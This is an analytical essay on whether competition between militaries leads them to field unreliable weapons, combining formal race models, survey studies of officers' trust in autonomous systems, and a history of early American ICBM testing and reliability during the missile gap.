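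The formula also shows how a mistaken belief could do the damage that Scharre fears. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that knows it is ahead by 0.4 will choose a safety level of 0.8. If it wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.1, as American officials might have during the missile gap scare, it will choose 0.2. The probability of disaster then rises from 20 to 80 percent, although the rival is no stronger.

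These percentages are useful only for showing whether safety rises or falls when something else changes. They are not estimates for any real weapon, since nobody can measure enmity or capability on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When knowing more makes things worse

One might expect better intelligence to calm a race, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it often has the opposite effect. They compared three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and everybody knows everything. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1.5:

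| Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% | 16% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. Suppose a team cuts safety by a tiny amount ε. With two teams and capabilities spread between 0 and µ, its chance of winning rises by only ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(2*e*), which is 0.75 in the top row of the table. Once two teams learn they are nearly level, each knows a small cut would decide the race.

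At lower enmity, public information is safer than private information in this example, because a team that discovers it has a clear lead can take fewer risks. A team that knows only its own weak capability has to assume a rival may be close.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that the harm done by public information depends partly on luck. In the earlier model the higher score always wins. They replaced that rule with one in which the higher score only makes winning more likely:

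P(A wins) = exp(*mk*ₐ) / [exp(*mk*ₐ) + exp(*mk*ᵦ)]

Here *k* is each state's capability minus its safety, and *m* is how decisive a small lead is. If state A's *k* is 0.1 higher than its rival's, A wins 52 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 percent when *m* is 10 and 99 percent when *m* is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information makes the race riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, the benefit of learning that the rival is far behind outweighs the harm of learning that it is close.

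Their historical example is the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In that race, accurate information about the rival would have reduced the pressure. They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers still have to search for something that works. Decisiveness would be higher for a better seeker on an existing missile than for a type of drone swarm that nobody has yet made work.

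### Leaders, laggards and the option to wait

A military that isn't ready can usually wait and learn more, but the models so far do not allow this. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, a preliminary draft) models two states that decide in each period whether to field a technology or keep learning. A state that fields early can use its most powerful version or a weaker one that it understands better. If it waits long enough, it learns enough to make the technology completely safe, unless its rival ends the race first.

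The results depend heavily on how far behind the laggard is. A laggard with little chance of winning doesn't take the risk. But if enmity is high and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of success, it fields that technology early and risks a disaster. After catching up, it can be more careful, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. Runners who are level can win honestly, those far behind give up, and those slightly too far behind to catch up honestly have the most reason to cut a corner.

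Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that the smallest gap is always the most dangerous when capabilities are public. In their model, the laggard never wins and nobody becomes safer by waiting, so the leader has to cut safety to protect a narrow lead. For weapons, waiting for a better version seems realistic in peacetime, but in a war an army may lose the ground it is defending before that version arrives.

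In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre worried that the Chinese military might take more risks in testing because it feels it is behind the United States, or because senior leaders have ordered it to field something. But he also said that the Chinese officers he had talked to were sceptical of AI and wanted humans to keep control.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states become more willing to use it. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always field their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster at each attempt is below about 17 percent. Above 17 percent the laggard can hold back, and above 20 percent the leader can too. Lowering the chance from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, although larger improvements reduce the risk.

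Target recognition could go wrong in the same way. The recogniser in the earlier example wrongly attacked 0.2 vehicles on average in open country. Suppose engineers halve its 1 percent error rate, and this persuades a commander to use the weapon in the town with a thousand civilian vehicles. Despite the lower error rate, it will then wrongly attack five vehicles on average, 25 times as many as in open country.

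### Does less safety buy speed?

All these models assume that a competitor can trade safety for a better chance of winning. For weapons this is only partly true.

Skipping tests is least likely to give a military an advantage when those tests show whether the weapon works. An army that skips them may field a weapon sooner, then find that it misses or that its own soldiers refuse to use it. In the model's terms, cutting *s* would then also lower *c*. Skipping a step does not always save time either. The F-35 went into production early, but this did not lead to quick fielding.

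An army gains much more by cutting tests of the danger to bystanders than by cutting tests of how well the weapon hits its targets. The bystander tests need far more trials, so dropping most of them saves a lot of time without making the weapon any worse at destroying tanks.

A military can also accept a less safe weapon because it acts faster in battle. Requiring a person to approve each target slows a weapon down. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but made them faster. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* compares this pressure for speed to high-frequency trading, where firms' algorithms act within milliseconds and have contributed to sudden crashes. Financial regulators responded with automatic trading halts, but nobody has the authority to impose a similar halt on two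 armies at war.

Speed matters more in some situations than in others, though. A ship under missile attack may have no time for human approval, whereas an army choosing which fuel depot to strike tomorrow has plenty. The argument for removing the person from the decision is strong only where a few seconds can determine whether the weapon survives or hits its target.

### Does the winner take all?

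In the models, the competitor that comes first gets the whole prize. Hardly any conventional weapon gives the military that fields it first such a large advantage. CNAS (2020) concluded that technology rarely gives a military a decisive advantage without the right organisation, training and ideas about how to fight. If a rival fields a better drone, an army can usually copy it, jam it or buy more of something else.

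The 1991 ground war against Iraq looks like a more decisive case, but it is better evidence for Scharre's adoption competition than for a race in which a few months matter. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* credits precision weapons, stealth aircraft and advanced sensors with helping the American-led coalition win the ground war in 100 hours. The United States had developed those technologies in the 1970s and 1980s, and the coalition had combined them into a working system.

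In the models, a smaller prize means lower enmity, because losing does less harm. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 chooses complete safety if enmity is 0.2 or lower, so a peacetime contest over a slightly better drone might not reduce safety at all. The same two armies could behave very differently in a war that one of them feared losing, because coming second would then be much more harmful.

The winner-take-all assumption also leaves out the danger that the loser causes a disaster. In practice both armies field their weapons, and the second one to do so can cause accidents too. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more relative to the winner's. Each side bears the whole delay caused by its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, since the other side may still cause the disaster.

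### Who pays for a failure

The disaster in these models hurts both competitors equally. That fits an accident that starts a nuclear war, but most weapon failures hurt one group much more than another.

When a weapon fails, the victims are sometimes soldiers of the army that fielded it. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American Patriot missile defence system failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), which traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software, notes that this was more than a third of the American service members killed in the war. An army has a strong reason to prevent such failures, whatever it thinks of its rival.

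A drone that mistakes a bus for a tank kills people who had no part in the decision to field it. The army may face a scandal, a court case or angry allies, but other people suffer most of the harm. *The IAEA Solution*, another model of technology competition, starts from this kind of mismatch between private benefits and widely spread risks.

A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how much this matters. Suppose that a faulty weapon still wins the race for the army that fields it. The failure costs that army *h*, where *h* = 1 means that the harm cancels out everything it gained by winning. It does the rival no extra harm. A laggard that stays behind now gets 1 − *e* whether or not the leader's weapon fails. To overtake, the laggard must again choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so its own weapon would fail with a probability of about 1 − *s* + Δ and its payoff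 would be 1 − *h*(1 − *s* + Δ). Overtaking isn't worthwhile if

*h*(1 − *s* + Δ) ≥ *e*, which gives *s* ≤ 1 + Δ − *e*/*h*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this. With the same numbers as before, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the results are:

| Who bears the harm | Cost to the army that fields the weapon (*h*) | Leader's safety | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
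| Both competitors, as in the original model | 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Only the army that fields it | 1 | 0.70 | 30% |
| Mostly that army | 0.8 | 0.58 | 42% |
| That army and bystanders | 0.6 | 0.37 | 63% |
| Mostly or entirely bystanders | 0.5 or less | 0.20 | 80% |

Safety is highest when the army that fields the weapon bears all the harm from a failure, because a laggard that skipped precautions to overtake the leader would then risk serious harm to itself. Safety falls as bystanders bear more of the harm. In the bottom row, a failure is no worse for the laggard than losing the race, so it would accept a weapon with no safety in order to win. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, at which point even a laggard that takes no precautions cannot catch up.

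States accept less safety when a failure would harm both sides than when it would harm only the state that fielded the weapon. If the leader's failure would also ruin the laggard, the laggard has an extra reason to overtake, because winning protects it from the leader's mistakes. Stafford and colleagues note that in a version of their model where the harm falls mainly on the state that fields the technology, states lack this motive to pre-empt a rival's accident, but competition still leads them to take more risk than they otherwise would.

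Even in the second row of the table, safety is far below the complete safety the leader would choose without a rival. Armies accept heavy losses of their own people to get new equipment quickly. Stafford and colleagues cite more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, as the military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets. Some of those deaths would have happened in any large training programme, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

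The value of *h* also depends on where the army uses the weapon. A target recogniser that confuses vehicles endangers the army's own side when its trucks are close to the enemy's tanks, so commanders then have a selfish reason to demand a low error rate. If the same recogniser flies deep into enemy territory, nearly all its mistakes will harm other people. An army under pressure from a rival would therefore probably keep its strict limits on fuzes, which protect the crew, and spend less time on the tests that protect civilians.

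## Why would a military refuse weapons it cannot rely on or control?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026) bases much of his case for military caution on the fact that an unsafe weapon is often a poor weapon. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who has worked for the Department of Defense, writes that "militaries want their systems to work" and like to have full control over them. He objects that some predictions of AI disasters assume armed forces will ignore interests that guide the rest of their behaviour, though he doesn't claim that states always act rationally.

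Horowitz had already written about speed and control in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on the subject, he examined how autonomous weapons may act faster and may leave people with less control over choices on the battlefield. An army that wants the speed may therefore have to give up some control, which it also values.

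### What a failure costs the army that fielded it

A ship that fires a missile and misses has warned the enemy and has one fewer missile. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, concludes that militaries are very unlikely to use autonomous munitions unless they are demonstrably better than semi-autonomous ones. People who want tighter rules also argue partly on the basis of military effectiveness. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings among the risks to it.

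Horowitz's argument depends on how the weapon compares with the alternative. More than two dozen militaries protect ships and bases with close-in weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. An operator normally chooses the targets. If too many missiles arrive at once, the operator can switch on an automatic mode, in which the computer chooses the targets, and can override it if something goes wrong. Navies accept this autonomy because the alternative is a missile hitting the ship.

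If the argument is right, armies will refuse unreliable autonomy only when they have something better. They will use unreliable guidance software on a jammed FPV drone that would otherwise crash. The same prediction follows from the race argument, so that case cannot show which of the two is right.

Friendly fire gives an army an even more direct reason for caution, as poison gas once did because it could drift back over the army's own trenches. One tired gunner may shoot at the wrong vehicle, but a software fault could make every copy of a weapon do so. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, which argues for a ban on autonomous weapons, accepts that the risk of friendly fire at machine speed gives militaries an incentive to keep people involved in the decision as a fail-safe.

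That incentive didn't prevent the accidents of 2003, when American Patriot missiles shot down allied aircraft. The soldiers had strong reason to avoid killing their own side, but Horowitz attributes the accidents to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

Commanders may also have to answer for what their weapons do. Horowitz argues that if armies held commanders responsible for an autonomous weapon's crimes, commanders would have a strong incentive to use it only when confident that it suited the situation. But he notes that nobody was personally accountable for the Patriot malfunction, and commanders have that incentive only if they expect to be held accountable. A bill described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* would help a little by requiring autonomous weapons to record how they selected their targets.

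### Predictable effects and control over escalation

An officer who sends drones to destroy a radar ten minutes before friendly aircraft fly past it needs to know what the drones will do. Drones are harder to predict when their software makes more of the choices. Horowitz, in a 2016 essay, describes the Harpy drone as fairly predictable because it only looks for a certain type of radar. A drone that patrols for insurgents would be much harder to predict, and he finds it difficult to imagine militaries trusting an algorithm to plan whole operations.

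The Harpy also shows that predictability may do little to protect civilians. Horowitz notes that the Harpy will destroy a radar even if it is on top of a school, so a planner can rely on the weapon completely and still be right to worry about where it will strike.

Political leaders also want control because they don't want a weapon to start or widen a war without their approval. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons pose an "always/never dilemma", in which they must always work when a leader authorises their use and never work otherwise. In 2016 Robin Rand, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers, wanted a crew aboard the new B-21. "I like the man in the loop", Rand said, especially for nuclear missions.

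Horowitz's 2026 article is mainly about nuclear weapons, and its conclusions only partly apply to drones. He writes that trust in nuclear systems matters much more than testing does for ordinary weapons. An army could therefore insist on human control of its nuclear missiles and be far more relaxed about a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

Horowitz also makes an exception for states that feel insecure. He thinks a country is less likely to take risks with AI the more confident it is that it could strike back after a nuclear attack. North Korea or Pakistan might find automation more tempting, and Russia has announced an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, though observers disagree about whether it exists. So fear of a rival matters even in the leading argument for restraint. Horowitz and the race theorists disagree more about how many states are frightened enough to take such risks than about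 what a frightened state would do.

Human control has political support in the United States too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites Vice President JD Vance's call to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands and urges Congress to guarantee that members of the armed forces have the final say over lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories evidently thought the military's own wish for control was not a sufficient guarantee.

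A person who keeps the final say can also lose most of the time needed to use it. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports this concern from a September 2026 hearing in Washington.

### Do officers trust autonomous weapons?

Soldiers tend to avoid equipment they distrust. Horowitz cites survey research, almost a decade old, in which soldiers who needed air support preferred an aircraft with a pilot aboard to a drone with the same capabilities.

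The most direct evidence on senior officers comes from Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Navy war colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an opponent of similar strength. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, including how precise the technology was, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1:

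| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of lowest | −0.31 |

An effect of 0.25 is one step on the original scale, so full autonomy lowered officers' trust in the technology by about a third of a step, and the highest number of civilian deaths lowered it by more than one step. Officers also trusted fully autonomous technology less when its purpose was to carry out strikes.

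This fits Horowitz's argument fairly well, but the officers did not reject autonomy. Their average trust in fully autonomous technology was 0.59, slightly above the neutral midpoint of 0.5, compared with 0.68 when people shared control. The sample was also small. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that nearly one hundred officers gave more than 800 ratings, and that these officers were not representative of the American military.

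Lushenko had expected officers to trust a technology more if adversaries were using it, but he found no such effect. The experiment couldn't really test the race argument, though, because every description was set in a war against a strong opponent and said that some other country (China, Russia, France, Turkey, Israel or Saudi Arabia) had adopted the technology. Some officers said they felt less confident in a technology when an adversary had adopted it, and one pointed out that China might then have found ways to counter it.

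*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested people's behaviour, rather than their opinions, for automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated civilians from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

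Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials, and civilians in 9.0 percent. In the trials where the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The adjustment matters because the cadets were already much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52 percent, which is hardly better than guessing.

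Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That number is hard to interpret because it appears to include cases where people kept a first answer that was already right.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", but only 4.6 percent when told testing was still under way. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, and in real life it would often be sensible. But in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the description said, so the cadets were relying on the description alone. The same habit would lead soldiers to trust a weapon too much if a programme manager had cut the bystander tests and still called it extensively tested.

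### Failures that the army doesn't notice

These reasons for caution are strongest when failures are frequent, visible and harmful to the side that fired the weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon with automatic target recognition attacks the wrong vehicle once in every thousand uses, and that a battalion uses it 200 times a year. The battalion would have an 82 percent chance of going the whole year without a wrong attack, but an army with 500 such battalions would make about a hundred wrong attacks a year.

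Defenders of the argument can reply that headquarters collects reports from all the battalions, and that the strict limits on fuzes show armed forces taking even one-in-a-million faults seriously. That reply is good for faults that kill soldiers, because someone always counts those deaths, but much weaker for a drone that strikes a bus far behind enemy lines. The drone has destroyed itself, the pilot may have lost the video before impact, and the battalion may record only a completed attack.

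Lushenko's results suggest that officers care about civilians. Civilian deaths reduced their trust more than anything else he varied, including the number of soldiers the technology saved. But his descriptions told the officers how many civilians had died. In practice, an officer would have to learn this from tests that the managers of a hurried programme are tempted to shorten, or from investigations after the attack.

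Two outside checks might make up for that. Military lawyers review an autonomous weapon before the United States fields it and could reject one that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. But their judgement can only be as good as the test results they receive.

Allies are the other check, because American forces depend on bases abroad and a host government can refuse to let them fight from its territory. Turkey's parliament did so before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though it objected to the war rather than to any weapon. A government whose voters had watched an autonomous drone kill a busload of people might do the same, and losing a base would harm the United States far more than the drone had helped it. In the race model, the army that fielded the weapon would then bear more of the harm. But the threat only works if the public learns what happened, and it matters much less to a country fighting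 from its own soil.

Enemy deception is even harder for defenders of the argument to address. Horowitz acknowledges that militaries around the world use computer systems with well-known security weaknesses, but he replies that a system which works well unless somebody hacks it is different from an algorithm that may fail because of poor training data. The distinction is reasonable, but a target recogniser can fall on either side of it. One that performs well until the enemy paints its trucks in a misleading pattern is like the hackable computer, which militaries do field, and soldiers would have no reason to distrust it until the enemy tried the trick. The best reply is that the Pentagon's directive already requires tests against an opponent who adapts, though testers can only try the tricks they think of.

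### When the buyers are not the users

The soldiers who bear the consequences of a bad weapon seldom decide whether to buy it. Horowitz concedes that governments expecting wars fought at machine speed may push AI on armed forces that are reluctant to adopt unproven technology. Voters may also push for AI weapons. In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinions changed if respondents believed another country was working on them.

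In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers may go along with this pressure without trusting the technologies. In his later paper, he adds that senior officers may have no choice about adopting AI, although they still have some say over how the military develops it and trains people to use it.

Slow adoption does not necessarily mean that officers are refusing a weapon, because bottlenecks can cause delays that look much the same from outside. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks facing the Pentagon, even though it wants a rapid AI transformation.

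Even a military that does refuse a weapon may have misjudged it. In Horowitz's account, people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and judge it accurately only with experience. He thinks the danger is greatest when militaries are enthusiastic enough to field an algorithm that still has serious safety problems. Trusting a technology too little is also fairly common. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones that were already mature, and their army probably fought worse as a result.

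## Did fear of a missile gap put unreliable missiles on alert?

The US Air Force put its first intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on alert in October 1959, and a year and a half later its generals still expected only about half of them to work. One common explanation for why the Air Force didn't wait for more reliable missiles is the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building ICBMs. In fact, the United States was ahead by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

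### A gap that existed on paper

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. According to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, American analysts had almost no human sources and only some radar and radio data from test launches, plus photographs from a few U-2 spy plane flights. In December 1957 they concluded that the Soviet ICBM had extremely high priority and might already be a crash programme. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in February 1959 that mass production had begun, CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

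Evidence against a missile gap soon began to emerge. A panel of missile experts had expected the Soviet Union to have made 30 to 40 test launches by the summer of 1959, but counted only 25 and dropped the idea of a Soviet crash programme. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's research on missiles, calculated that building the forecast force would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. But the U-2 had never photographed large parts of the country, so analysts could still suppose that the missiles were there. President Eisenhower had also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet complaints.

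Bird and Bird, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and two documents in the State Department's historical series (a State Department memo of 6 September 1961 and the estimate that followed it) show how the forecasts for mid-1961 shrank:

| When analysts made the estimate | Main estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
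| February 1960 | 140–200 | 200 |
| Later in 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 125 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 (Air Force) |
| Actual number | 4 | |

The Army and Navy had put the number at 50 in 1960, which was still more than ten times too high. The Air Force had forecast 700 launchers for mid-1963, but the Soviet Union had 91.

Photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellites, largely settled whether there was a missile gap. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. Analysts still needed another year of pictures, because they could rule out hidden missiles only by photographing every place the missiles might be. Meanwhile, in the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

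The Soviet Union had so few missiles because its leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to field only a small number of the first type and press on with a smaller, more practical one, according to the September 1961 estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). This is decent evidence of restraint, since the United States was rushing to build its own missiles at the time. But American analysts thought the first Soviet missile was reliable, just too cumbersome, so the decision doesn't show that the Soviet military refused unreliable weapons. Khrushchev could also get some of the political benefit of a large force by pretending to have one.

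### Building the bases before testing the missile

The Air Force used a method called concurrency, in which it designed, tested and fixed missiles while also mass-producing them, building bases and training crews. A cautious military would have finished testing and fixing a missile before starting the rest. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces the method to a calendar of "decision dates" that planners drew up in October 1954 so that every component, test site and training programme would be ready when it was needed. Another article in the magazine notes that the Air Force used concurrency for all its ballistic missiles.

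Concurrency can save years if the design is sound. But if a test reveals a fault, the Air Force has to repair missiles it has already built, and perhaps the bases too.

Testing and deployment of Atlas, the first American ICBM, overlapped considerably. Neufeld (1990), in an official Air Force history of the missile programmes, dates the start of work on Atlas facilities to May 1957, a month before the first Atlas flew. The Atlas D, the first version to enter service, began its test flights in April 1959, and the first three failed. A crew from Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's nuclear bombers and missiles, successfully fired one on 9 September. On 31 October, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas*, three Atlas Ds with nuclear warheads went on alert in California. The first series of fifteen test flights continued for another two months.

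Spaceline's *Atlas D Fact Sheet* attributes the early start on launch sites mainly to the perceived missile gap. That is doubtful because work on the sites began five months before Sputnik, and concurrency was by then almost three years old. General Thomas White, later the Air Force chief of staff, had also accepted before Sputnik that the first ICBMs would probably have "certain marginal technical features".

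Fear of the Soviet Union already motivated these decisions, but it was vaguer than the later fear of a missile gap. Neufeld describes American officials reacting to reports of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles and to the Soviet hydrogen bomb test of August 1953. In 1955 the National Security Council called for an ICBM "at the earliest possible date".

Sputnik changed how much the United States spent on missiles. In 1956 and 1957 the Eisenhower administration slowed the missile programmes to save costs. It cut contractors' overtime and, in the summer of 1957, suspended production plans for two shorter-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter. On 5 October, the day after Sputnik went up, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson approved a production plan for four squadrons of Atlas and four of Titan, a second ICBM. Wilson's successor soon told the president that the existing plans were only "of historical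 interest". The alarm over Sputnik almost certainly made the force larger and sped up its deployment, but the Air Force had decided to accept a flawed first missile before Sputnik.

### Two services, one enemy, different tests

Thor and Jupiter are useful to compare because the Air Force and the Army developed them at the same time against the same enemy. The GAO, Congress's auditor, compared the two in *Findings Resulting From Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960). The programs differed mainly in captive testing, where engineers clamp a complete missile to the ground and run its engines.

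The Air Force had planned to begin Thor's flight tests two months after the first captive test, a schedule it openly called "maximum risk." It then brought the flights forward by seven months. The test stands arrived ten months late, partly because the Air Force and its contractor were arguing about who would pay for them. Thors therefore started flying 16 months before any complete Thor was captive-tested, and the results were poor. The Army captive-tested every Jupiter before flying it and got better results.

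The two services also reacted differently when turbopumps, which feed fuel to the engines, began to fail in late 1957. The Army stopped flying Jupiters from February to May 1958 while engineers fixed the pumps, and had no more failures of that kind. The Air Force kept flying its missiles, and the GAO concluded that the Air Force could have avoided losing one Atlas and one Thor without delaying the programme.

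Both services faced the same Soviet threat, so it cannot explain why only the Air Force skipped the tests. Skipping them did not clearly save time either. Thors waited more than four months on average after reaching the launch site in Florida, largely for modifications, while the Army launched its Jupiters within a month of arrival. The Air Force refused to show the GAO many of the programme's records, which limited what the GAO could see. Still, this is good evidence that a military under pressure from a rival has some choice about how much testing to give up.

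### About half would work

In May 1961 a House committee asked Air Force generals how reliable their missiles were. *Missile Procurement, Air Force*, a transcript of the hearing, includes figures that the public version left blank. Lieutenant General Mark Bradley said that missiles were "not nearly as reliable as they must be" and put the ones on launch pads at about 50 percent. *Missile Procurement, Air Force* (1961) gives these expectations:

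| Missile | Expected reliability |
|---|---|
| Atlas already on launch pads | About 50% |
| Atlas F, the last version | 85% (contract goal) |
| Titan I | About 50% at first, rising to 70% |
| Titan II | 70–75% at first, rising to 90% |
| Air Force objective for a missile system | 90% |

The Atlas E, the model between the D and the F, had just finished its development tests, and the Air Force planned to hand the first squadrons to SAC that August.

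The missiles had done better in test and space launches, where 159 of 231 were complete successes and 34 were partial ones. One congressman asked why missiles did worse on operational pads when engineers had learned so much from the tests. Bradley replied that the people who fired the test missiles had worked with them from the start, whereas SAC's crews had to make a new missile work with new pads and new equipment.

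The crews had already shown how large that difference could be. According to the San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Operational Readiness, Brief Deployment Then Stand-Down*, SAC's crews were supposed to be ready to take over Atlas in September 1960, almost a year after the first missiles went on alert, but their first five launches failed. Investigators concluded that the Air Force was nowhere near ready to operate Atlas without supervision.

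The Air Force responded with Golden Ram, a nine-month programme that simplified the manuals and procedures and retrained the crews. It ended in August 1961 after five successful launches in a row, the last two without help from the manufacturer. Five successes are encouraging but limited evidence of reliability, because a missile that works 70 percent of the time would pass such a test about one time in six. If the Air Force kept launching until it got five in a row, even a mediocre missile would probably have passed eventually.

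Reaching 90 percent was hard because a missile needs nearly all its parts to work, and Atlas had about 40,000 of them. If every part were essential and failures were independent, a missile that worked nine times out of ten would need parts that each failed no more than about 2.6 times in a million, which is close to the standard for fuzes.

The Air Force didn't keep these missiles for long. All thirteen Atlas squadrons were operational by Christmas 1962. The Air Force began taking them off alert in May 1964 and had nearly finished by March 1965. It also retired Titan I in 1965. Low reliability was only part of the reason. Both missiles used liquid oxygen, which crews had to load just before launch, and this made the missiles slow to launch, expensive and hard to maintain. Minuteman, which burned solid fuel, was much cheaper to run and could launch almost at once.

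### Why a 50 percent missile was still worth having

Planners could make up for unreliable missiles by aiming several at each target. If each missile has a 50 percent chance of working and failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 75 percent with two missiles and 87.5 percent with three. In general, if each missile works with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

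A SAC officer did similar sums for missile manufacturers in February 1960. Anderson (1960), in *What Reliability Means to SAC*, supposed that SAC wanted a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 200 targets, and that one warhead would be enough for each. With missiles that worked 80 percent of the time, it would need 400 that had survived an enemy attack. At 40 percent it would need 1,200. (He stressed that the figures were only illustrations.)

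Anderson cared even more about knowing the missiles' reliability than about raising it. For targeting, he would rather be certain that a missile had low reliability than have little confidence in a claim of 100 percent. For example, if 8 out of 20 test missiles work, the true reliability could easily be lower than 40 percent. A planner who wanted to be 90 percent confident would assume only 25 percent and would need about ten missiles per target instead of six. Skipping realistic tests was therefore a disadvantage even for a military willing to accept failures. But SAC did not yet have permission to fire missiles from its operational bases, so it had to estimate how a missile in Wyoming would perform from launches in California and Florida.

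The sums also assume that one missile's failure has nothing to do with another's. Suppose instead that there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden design fault that would stop every missile of that type, and that without the fault each missile works 62.5 percent of the time. Each missile still has a 50 percent chance overall, but extra missiles now help much less:

| Missiles aimed at the target | Chance that at least one works, if failures are independent | With a possible shared fault |
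|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 69% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 76% |
| 5 | 97% | 79% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 80% |

Adding missiles cannot raise the last column above 80 percent, because when the fault is present they all fail. Flight tests would probably reveal a fault that always stopped the missile, but they could miss one that appeared only with age or in the field. Using different kinds of weapon against the same target helps, since a bomber is unlikely to share a missile's faults.

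The Navy's Polaris missile may have had a shared fault of this kind. Its warhead, the W47, had a safety device to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. Later histories report that the device could jam as it aged, which would have left many warheads unable to detonate, though the exact share is uncertain. A full test could easily have missed the problem. In May 1962 a submarine fired a Polaris with a live warhead, which exploded as planned. The National Interest's *The U.S. Military's Worst Fear* describes this as the only such test the United States has ever made of a strategic missile. A year earlier, a congressman at the House hearing had counted 32 Polaris missiles as ready to fire. It is harder to say how much haste contributed to the W47's problems, because a pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 also limited what designers could check.

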